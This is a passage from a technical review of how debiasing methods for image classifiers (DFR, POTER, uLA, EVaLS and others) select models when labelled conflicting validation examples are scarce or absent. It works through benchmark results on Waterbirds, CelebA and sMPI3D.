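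Published standard deviations mostly exclude this error. The five DFR runs on Waterbirds differ by only 0.2 points, but all five used the same validation set. Nearly all work on Waterbirds uses that set, so repeated runs don't show how the results would change with 133 different waterbirds on land.

A large search makes the problem worse. Take an extreme case with two conflicting validation examples and 20 configurations, each of which classifies a conflicting example correctly half the time. One configuration gets both right with probability 1/4. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one of the 20 does so is

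1 − (3/4)²⁰ = 99.7%

Suppose 20 models are each right half the time on conflicting examples, and the validation set contains only two such examples. On average, five of the models will get both right, though all 20 are equally bad. A good model that is right 90% of the time will miss at least one of the two 19% of the time, and will then score below the bad models that got both right. With ten examples, the chance that any of the 20 gets a perfect score by luck drops to 2%.

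Assuming independence exaggerates the chance of a perfect score, because configurations of the same method often make the same mistakes. If all 20 made identical predictions, the chance would be only 25%. Real searches fall somewhere between full independence and identical predictions.

### A study with two minority examples per group

Delzer and Bender worked under nearly these conditions in their reproducibility study of April 2026. For four of their five datasets, they used 800 training and 200 validation images. Each minority group made up 1% of both sets, which meant eight training images and two validation images. They selected models by the average of the four groups' accuracies, so a single minority image could change the validation score by 12.5 points.

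The clearest example is P-ClArC, which estimates the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the spurious feature, then removes that direction. Its most important setting is the layer where it does this. On one version of CelebA, with gender as the spurious feature, the validation score was highest for layer 1, but test accuracy was highest for layer 6. On Squares, a synthetic dataset in which the label is the brightness of a small square and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background, validation and test accuracy were both highest for layer 1.

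Delzer and Bender suggest that two images may be enough to represent a group when the features are as simple as brightness, but not when they are as varied as gender. Their results for a related method, RR-ClArC, fit this explanation. Among its 20 best-scoring models on Squares, validation accuracy was higher than test accuracy but followed roughly the same trend.

Errors in the group labels also made validation scores less reliable for choosing a model. On Follicles, a set of microscope images with larger minority groups, the RR-ClArC model with the best validation score also did best on the test set when the researchers used the true group labels. When they used labels inferred from the model's explanations, choosing by validation score worked about as well as choosing at random.

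Training on so few examples didn't work well either. Delzer and Bender ran DFR on images taken from the training set, so that every method had the same data. On the version of Squares with two minority groups, they had eight images per group, and average group accuracy rose only from 51.1% to 52.1%. On Follicles, they had 93 images per group, and average group accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.7%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.8%.

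Besides the number of images, the datasets differed in how well the network classified DFR's images before refitting. On most of the small datasets, it already classified all 32 correctly, so refitting had almost nothing to correct. On Follicles, its accuracy started at 81.6%. DFR did help on one version of a tumour dataset, where using eight images per group raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 60.5%. But these results give no reason to think that a developer with a handful of conflicting examples can avoid the problem by training on them instead of tuning.

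### Using conflicting examples as a reference

POTER, the reweighting method of Jo and colleagues, uses conflicting validation images in a third way. The classifier never trains on them, but they determine how much each training image counts. For each class, POTER finds the cheapest way to turn the distribution of training images into the distribution of reference images, where the cost of a move is the squared distance between the features of two images. This is an optimal transport problem. Its solution also gives a number f for each training image, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had more weight. The image's weight in training is then proportional to

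exp(−f / τ)

where a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal. Images that resemble the reference set get a low f and a high weight. On Waterbirds, where equal weighting would give every image a weight of 1, waterbirds on land average 10.19 and waterbirds on water 1.87. For landbirds, the averages are 6.32 on water and 0.31 on land.

Jo and colleagues tested how good the reference set has to be:

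| Reference set on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| all 599 conflicting validation images | 90.9% |
| a random 25% of them | 91.1% |
| a random 10% of them | 89.8% |
| all 599, with 10% of class labels flipped | 87.9% |
| all 599, with 20% flipped | 85.7% |
| all 599, with 30% flipped | 82.5% |

Reducing the reference set to about 60 images lowers accuracy by only a point. But the other settings stayed the same, so Jo and colleagues apparently still selected models by worst-group accuracy on the whole validation set. The result therefore shows that 60 images can be enough to set the weights, but not that 60 labelled images are enough in total. A developer with only 60 would have about 13 waterbirds on land for both weighting and tuning, and accuracy measured on 13 examples has a standard error of about 11 points when the true accuracy is 80%.

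The results with wrong labels are more surprising. The reference set has 466 landbirds and 133 waterbirds, so flipping 30% of the labels means about 140 landbirds are labeled as waterbirds and only 93 waterbirds are labeled correctly. About 60% of the birds labeled as waterbirds are then landbirds, but worst-group accuracy is still 82.5%, compared with 62.6% for ERM in the same paper.

Clean conflicting examples also help when the *training* labels are noisy. JTT then repeats mislabelled images too. With 30% of the Waterbirds training labels flipped, its worst-group accuracy falls from 84.6% to 2.7%, according to figures Jo and colleagues take from an earlier paper. POTER's falls from 90.9% to 85.3%. JTT had labelled validation data for tuning, but tuning could not make up for repeating mislabelled images in training.

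Jo and colleagues conclude that POTER's version without group annotations, which reached 89.3%, can work when the validation data are representative of the test distribution. Representative validation data probably wouldn't be enough on CelebA, because its validation set resembles both the training set and the test set, so matching the training images to it would hardly change their weights.

### Examples that cover only some spurious features

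A large set of conflicting examples may cover only one spurious feature. A thousand images of waterbirds on land would not help reduce a model's reliance on a photographer's watermark if the watermark matches the correct label in all of them.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses this problem for edited images, which are artificial conflicting examples. A program might replace a photograph's background or remove a watermark, and an automatic checker accepts the edit if the object looks unchanged. (Alavi calls the checker a validator, but it is unrelated to a validation set.) The edits cover a spurious feature if they randomise it so that it no longer predicts the label.

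The main result concerns a simplified linear model in which every feature has a strength. After training on the edited images, the model classifies an image correctly if this score is above zero:

strength of the true feature + strengths of uncovered features that point to the correct label − strengths of uncovered features that point to a wrong one

Suppose the bird's shape has a strength of 2, the background 3 and the watermark 4. The scores are then:

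| Background | Watermark | Nothing covered | Watermark covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aligned | aligned | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| conflicting | aligned | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| aligned | conflicting | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| conflicting | conflicting | −5 | −1 | 2 |

Covering the watermark makes the model fail on images in the second row, which it used to get right because the watermark outweighed the misleading background. The lowest score in each column still rises, from −5 to −1 to 2. Alavi proves that this always happens in the model, so worst-group accuracy never falls as the edits cover more features, although accuracy on a single group can.

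The proof applies to training on edits in an idealised setting, so it is only tentative evidence about tuning or last-layer retraining with real photographs. But it points to a gap in benchmarks like Waterbirds, whose four groups depend on only one spurious feature. If a method makes a model rely more on another spurious feature, worst-group accuracy may not reveal it.

Alavi also works out how many bad edits such training can tolerate. A bad edit changes the bird itself but keeps the old label, and the checker misses it. Suppose the true feature agrees with the label in 95% of the training data and each spurious feature does so in 80%. If the edits cover all spurious features, then by Alavi's formula the model classifies every group correctly as long as bad edits make up less than 50% of the data. The limit drops to about 17% if the edits leave out one spurious feature and to 1% if they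 leave out two.

The limit can be even lower if the training data have no noise and the model fits every example. In one simulation, a single bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero, though regularisation made the model somewhat more tolerant of bad edits. POTER tolerates far more errors in its reference set, perhaps because its classifier never trains on the mislabelled images. The collapse in Alavi's model also happens only if the uncovered spurious features predict the correct label in every genuine training example. One genuine conflicting example makes the model give the true feature some weight again, although it may take many more to classify every group correctly.

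## Whether models can be selected without labelled conflicting examples

A developer with only a few labelled conflicting examples cannot reliably tune or train on them. But an ordinary held-out set usually contains some unlabelled conflicting examples. If software could find these well enough to score models, developers could select models without group labels, and it would be harder to argue that debiasing research has to tune on those labels. TAB avoids the problem because it has no debiasing settings to tune, and POTER's version without annotations relied on a balanced validation set. Other researchers have tried to replace worst-group accuracy.

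### A stand-in for the spurious feature

Tsirigotis and colleagues propose a method called uLA (unsupervised logit adjustment). It relies on the tendency of a weak classifier, trained to predict the label, to learn the spurious feature instead:

1. Train a network on the training images without labels, using self-supervised learning. In the version they mostly use, the network learns to give two altered copies of the same image similar features, and copies of different images different ones.
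2. Freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its features to predict the class. This classifier's answers stand in for the spurious feature.
3. Sort the validation images into pseudo-groups by their true class and the stand-in's answer.
4. Pick the model with the highest average accuracy over the pseudo-groups.

With K classes, the score of a model f is

score(f) = (1/K²) · Σ acc(f; y, b), summed over every true class y and every stand-in answer b

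where acc(f; y, b) is the model's accuracy on validation images of class y for which the stand-in answered b. For tasks with few classes, such as Waterbirds and CelebA, they use the lowest of these accuracies instead of the average.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 bird photographs and two candidate models:

| True class | Stand-in's answer | Images | Model C correct | Model D correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
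| Landbird | landbird | 700 | 693 (99%) | 665 (95%) |
| Landbird | waterbird | 40 | 20 (50%) | 34 (85%) |
| Waterbird | landbird | 10 | 4 (40%) | 8 (80%) |
| Waterbird | waterbird | 250 | 245 (98%) | 235 (94%) |
| Average accuracy | | | 96.2% | 94.2% |
| Average over pseudo-groups | | | 71.75% | 88.5% |
| Worst pseudo-group | | | 40% | 80% |

C has the highest average accuracy, while D does best on both versions of the new score. The score can be computed without labelling backgrounds or suspecting that they matter. But it doesn't make up for a shortage of conflicting examples. The smallest pseudo-group has only ten images, so each image still changes its accuracy by 10 points.

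uLA also uses the stand-in to train the debiased model, which starts from the pretrained network. During training, it adjusts the model's score for each class:

adjusted score for y = model's score for y + η · log P(y | stand-in's answer)

Suppose that 95% of the training images the stand-in classifies as waterbirds are waterbirds. For a landbird among them, the extra term with η = 1 is log 0.05, or about −3, for the correct class and almost 0 for the wrong one. To classify the image correctly during training, the model must therefore find other evidence that the bird is a landbird. The extra term is removed at test time. With η = 0, training is ordinary ERM, so η is the kind of setting for which average accuracy is a poor selection criterion.

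The stand-in seems to rely heavily on spurious features. On Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting examples, a linear classifier trained to name the digit was 98.9% accurate on data with the training mix but 27.0% accurate on balanced data. On CelebA, its accuracy fell from 94.0% to 75.4%.

### Why the stand-in has to be weak

Suppose the stand-in in the example had learned to classify every bird correctly. All the images in the second and third rows would then move into the other two. Model C would get 96.4% of the landbirds and 95.8% of the waterbirds right, compared with 94.5% and 93.5% for D. C would be selected again, because the score would be accuracy averaged over the two classes.

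Tsirigotis and colleagues warn that a stand-in network trained in the ordinary supervised way may fit the whole training set, including the conflicting examples, in which case its predictions reveal little about the spurious feature. A linear classifier on frozen features has much less capacity to memorise those examples.

They compared the two kinds of stand-in on corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes where each class usually has its own type of visual noise. With 1% conflicting examples, they searched the same ranges of settings with each stand-in and checked how well each candidate's validation score predicted its balanced test accuracy. The correlation was 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.89) with the self-supervised stand-in and 0.69 (0.59 to 0.77) with the supervised one. The intervals overlap only slightly. Even the supervised stand-in was informative,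 though the comparison covers just one dataset.

The search also tunes the linear classifier's training time, so different candidates can be scored on different pseudo-groups. A candidate with an overtrained classifier could get a high score because its pseudo-groups no longer isolate the conflicting images. The correlation of 0.82 suggests that this caused little trouble on corrupted CIFAR-10, but scoring every candidate on the same pseudo-groups would be safer.

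### Results on the standard benchmarks

The table compares worst-group accuracies of methods that select models in different ways. Logit correction (LC) is an earlier method that resembles uLA but trains its biased and debiased networks together. GEORGE clusters an ERM model's features, trains Group DRO on the clusters and selects the checkpoint with the best worst-cluster accuracy.

| Method | Groups used for selection | Waterbirds | CelebA |
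|---|---|---|---|
| uLA | inferred | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Bardenhagen and colleagues | inferred | 78.5% | 78.9% |
| GEORGE | inferred | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| MaskTune | none, no selection step | 86.4% | 78.0% |
| LC | true | 90.5% | 88.1% |
| JTT | true | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| ERM, larger search | true | 85.5% | 79.7% |

On Waterbirds, uLA is about level with ERM tuned on true group labels. This result also owes something to the benchmark. Tsirigotis and colleagues used the balanced official validation set, so their pseudo-groups had far more conflicting images to draw on than a developer's would. (The features on Waterbirds weren't self-supervised either. They came from a network pretrained on ImageNet.)

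CelebA is better evidence because its validation set is not rebalanced. On this dataset, uLA beats the tuned ERM by 7 points and JTT by 5, and trails LC by less than 2. The standard deviation over five runs is 3.7 points, so the exact margins are uncertain, but a good result evidently did not require group labels.

Tsirigotis and colleagues did use some knowledge of the spurious features in pretraining. Randomly recolouring images, for example, would have removed colour as a cue on Colored MNIST, so they used labels for the spurious features to check that the features survived the image alterations. This makes the comparison fairer, but a developer who doesn't know the spurious feature cannot run the same check.

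MaskTune's 86.4% warrants even more caution, because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues got only 35.7% from it on Waterbirds when they chose its masking threshold by average accuracy. The experiments differ in other ways too, but a setting fixed in advance can work well because its designers already knew the benchmark.

### Selecting on inferred groups

Inferred groups are only useful if the score uses them in the right way. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, the third selection rule assigns each held-out example to one of the groups inferred from the training data. It uses the output of a reference model that is supposed to rely on spurious features, and picks the group whose average output is closest. An example of class y in group g then gets the weight

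w(y, g) = P(y) / P(y | g)

The weighting makes the class proportions the same in every group. SCILL, the paper's own method, forms groups within which the spurious features hardly predict the label. After the weighting, those features should hardly predict the label in the validation set as a whole, so using them does little to improve a model's validation performance.

On the digits with two spurious features, colour and a black patch, test accuracy with the IRM penalty was:

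| Method | In-distribution selection | Inferred groups | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCILL | 62.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| EIIL | 50.6% | 51.0% | 63.6% |

For SCILL, selecting models with the inferred groups worked as well as selecting them with the oracle. For EIIL, the inferred groups were useless, even though the candidates included better models. EIIL divides the data into a majority group, where the spurious features tend to point to the correct label, and a minority group, where they don't. On these digits, both groups contain the two classes in nearly equal numbers, so the weights are close to 1 and the score is almost the same as ordinary validation accuracy. Replacing EIIL's groups with the true majority and minority groups did not help, as test accuracy was 50.7% under both in-distribution and inferred-group selection. Scoring by the lower of the two groups' accuracies would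 presumably have revealed which models relied on colour.

SCILL did not use a rebalanced validation set here, but conflicting examples were common among the 5,000 validation images. The result also depended on the threshold for splitting groups. Thresholds of 10, 15 and 20 worked about equally well, while a threshold of 5 lowered test accuracy from 67.5% to 61.9% when models were selected using inferred groups. On HANS, the reference model used hand-made features such as word overlap, so someone had to know the bias in advance.

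Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, select models by their accuracy on the worst inferred group. Their method, EVaLS, retrains the last layer of an ERM model, as DFR does, but without group labels. They split the validation set in two and, from one part, retrain on the k images with the highest loss and the k with the lowest loss in each class. They divide the other part into groups with EIIL's procedure and then by class, and choose the k and other settings that give the highest accuracy on the worst of these groups.

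These sets don't have to match the true groups. On average, the share of minority examples within a class differs by 28.7 percentage points between the two sets. That difference can be enough to select a model, since the earlier model B would rank above model A even on a set with 10% conflicting examples.

This approach assumes that an ERM model's errors reveal which examples are conflicting. On Waterbirds, the official validation set would again make the task easier, this time for both retraining and selection. But inferred groups have an advantage over labelled ones when some spurious features are unknown. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset with two spurious features and treated only one as known. They report that EVaLS made models more robust to both features than methods that used group labels for the known one.

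### Worst-class accuracy

A simpler substitute is to measure accuracy separately for each class and pick the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class, without inferring groups. In the earlier example, waterbirds are the worst class for both models, so this method picks C, which has 95.8% accuracy on them compared with 93.5% for the other model. The few conflicting images barely affect the accuracy of a whole class.

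The result changes if the same models are evaluated on a validation set in which half the examples in each class are conflicting. C's accuracy is then 74.5% on landbirds and 69% on waterbirds, compared with 90% and 87% for D. Selecting by worst-class accuracy therefore picks D without group labels, but only because someone balanced the backgrounds in the validation set.

On CelebA, blond men make up about 6% of the blond portraits in the training set, so raising accuracy on them by 40 points would raise accuracy on the blond class by little more than 2. Worst-class selection could still help indirectly. Only 15% of the portraits show blond hair, so ordinary training tends to favour the other class, and a model that predicts "blond" more often will also classify more blond men correctly. This depends on the rarest group belonging to the rarer class, as it does in both CelebA and Waterbirds.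 BAM's rule of choosing the model with the smallest accuracy difference between classes has the same limitation. If the classes were equally common and the spurious feature harmed both equally, neither rule would do much to identify models that perform well on the rarest group.

### Easy and hard examples

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* builds the inferred groups into the model. Its neural classification tree trains for one to three epochs, then splits each class into an easy branch for the training images it classified correctly and a hard branch for those it misclassified. It continues training with a separate output for each branch and may split the branches again.

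This works if the early model mostly follows the spurious feature. Let ρ be the share of aligned examples and ε the probability that the early model's answer departs from the spurious feature. In a two-class task, the share of conflicting examples among its errors is then

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, conflicting examples make up 72% of the errors, so errors are a good way to find them. With ε = 0.2, the share drops to 17%.

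To select models, the method groups validation images by the branch to which the model assigns them and takes the lowest accuracy over these groups. A branch also determines the predicted class, so this score measures how often the predictions from each branch are right. Worst-group accuracy measures how often the model gets each true group right. The two can differ, but they often rank the checkpoints of a training run similarly:

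| Dataset | Rank correlation with true worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.92 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.90 |
| Waterbirds | 0.87 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.71 |
| UMNIST (digits, with few eights) | 0.43 |

On UMNIST, the model must distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and eights are rare in training. ERM already reaches a worst-group accuracy of 93.9%, and many eights therefore end up in the easy branch. The tree still reaches 93.7%. The poor selection score did little harm here because the rare examples weren't hard.

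The validation sets for Waterbirds and Colored MNIST were balanced, which probably made the score more reliable on both. The tree reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, close to uLA's 86.5% on CelebA, even though CelebA's validation set was not balanced. The researchers also used the score to guide a search of 50 to 100 trials per dataset, but the correlations cover only checkpoints within a run, so they don't show how well the score ranks different settings. The search did not include the number of epochs before the first split, which varied between datasets. This is the same kind of setting as JTT's T, which researchers normally choose with group labels.

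Kumar's perturbation method does not require choosing an early epoch. Its rationale is that a converged network classifies aligned images by a shared rule but has to memorise the conflicting ones individually, which makes those predictions fragile. Blurring each Waterbirds training image changed the prediction for about 70% of conflicting images, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Aligned images are so common that they still made up 293 of the 462 images flagged this way. Even so, balancing the flagged and unflagged images within each class raised worst-group accuracy to 80.8%, achieving more than four fifths of the gain from using true group labels.

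This method finds conflicting training examples but doesn't choose between finished models. It also has its own setting, the blur size, which Kumar set at about a tenth of the image's width to remove fine detail while keeping coarse structure and colour. That suits Waterbirds, where the colours of a lake or forest survive blurring better than the shape of a beak. If the spurious feature were a small watermark, blurring might instead change predictions on the aligned images. The experiment used one dataset, one run and one blur size, so it doesn't show how much blur size matters. The 80.8% is still lower than what Youbi Idrissi and colleagues got from ERM with a large search and group labels.

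Other methods need no group labels but still depend on which images are held out. In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) look for features shared by images that belong to different classes but that a model assigns to the same class. They then retrain the model's last layer so that its predictions no longer rely on these features. Nobody has to name the spurious feature, but the held-out images must be varied enough for the model to make mistakes that reveal it. If every waterbird in the set were on water and every landbird on land, the model would make few such mistakes.

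### When the spurious feature is slower to learn

Most of these substitutes assume that a network picks up the spurious feature early or easily. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, tested what happens when it takes longer. In their SpuCoSun dataset, the label is one of four types of scene and the spurious feature is a type of object added to it. In the fast version, each type of object has only one form, so sports equipment is always a golf ball. In the slow version it can be a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball. Worst-group accuracy was:

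| Method | Source of training groups | Fast version | Slow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group balancing | true labels | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| JTT | inferred | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | inferred | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | inferred | 64.4% | 65.9% |

SPARE clusters a network's outputs early in training. On the fast version, the three methods that infer groups do about as well as balancing with true labels. On the slow version, they do 4 to 14 points worse than balancing with true labels because they misclassify more minority examples as majority ones. All four methods were tuned on a balanced, group-labelled validation set, so using group labels to select models did not make up for badly inferred training groups. The same mistakes would probably affect scores based on inferred groups.

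Joshi and colleagues also propose a faster way to tune such methods. Normally a researcher has to infer groups, train a second model on them and measure its worst-group accuracy for every combination of settings. Their approach instead checks how accurately the method separates majority from minority examples, before the second model is trained. This accuracy correlated strongly with final worst-group accuracy, though slightly less so for SPARE, and using it cut the computing time for selection by a factor of about 100. But checking the groups requires true group labels on the validation set, so this approach doesn't reduce the annotation needed.

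Selection scores that assume the easier feature is spurious have a more basic limit. They would fail on Lin and colleagues' dataset in which colour was the right feature, just as EIIL did. They use this assumption in place of labelled conflicting examples, but a developer without any such examples cannot test it.

### No conflicting examples at all

Inferring groups cannot reveal conflicting examples if neither the training set nor the validation set contains any. Tsirigotis and colleagues created this situation with sMPI3D, a set of photographs of a robot arm holding a coloured object. The task is to name the object's shape, and its colour is the spurious feature. There are six shapes and six colours, but each shape appears in only some of the colours during training and validation. The test set has all 36 pairs in equal proportions. With three colours per shape, the training set might include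 red cubes and blue spheres, while blue cubes appear only in the test set.

| Colours per shape | Test images with a familiar pair | ERM | Group DRO | JTT | LC | uLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 31.3% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 48.9% | 45.0% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 67.8% | 61.7% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 83.1% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 94.6% | 98.1% |

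A model that recognised every familiar pair and failed on every new one would score the percentage in the second column. Most of the results for ERM, Group DRO and JTT are close to that score. With three colours per shape, uLA must have got at least 61% of the new pairs right, even if it made no mistakes on the familiar ones.

Group labels don't help select a model here. With three colours per shape, the validation set contains 18 of the 36 shape-colour pairs, all equally common. Average accuracy and group-balanced accuracy are therefore the same apart from sampling noise, and neither measures performance on the 18 missing pairs. Group DRO, which can give more weight to rare groups, has the same problem in training because it can't weight a group that has no examples.

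uLA's success doesn't show that its selection score can work without conflicting examples. On this dataset, Tsirigotis and colleagues fixed η at 1, so the score did not choose the strength of the debiasing. They also tried replacing the stand-in with the true spurious feature. This made little difference on CelebA and corrupted CIFAR-10 but a large one on sMPI3D, which means that the stand-in represented colour poorly there. They conclude that uLA's lead over the other methods came from self-supervised pretraining.

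Another of their measurements supports this. With three colours per shape, a linear classifier on the pretrained features scored 66.1% on balanced test data without any debiasing, which closes 18 of the 33 points between ERM and uLA. Pretraining probably helps because it uses no labels, so it doesn't push the network to discard information about shape in combinations where colour already narrows down the answer.

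sMPI3D is still easier in one respect than the earlier example of cows on grass and camels on sand. Colour alone identifies the right shape only a third of the time when there are three colours per shape, so the training data show that colour is not enough. The cow and camel photographs contain no such evidence, however well the pretrained features describe the animals.
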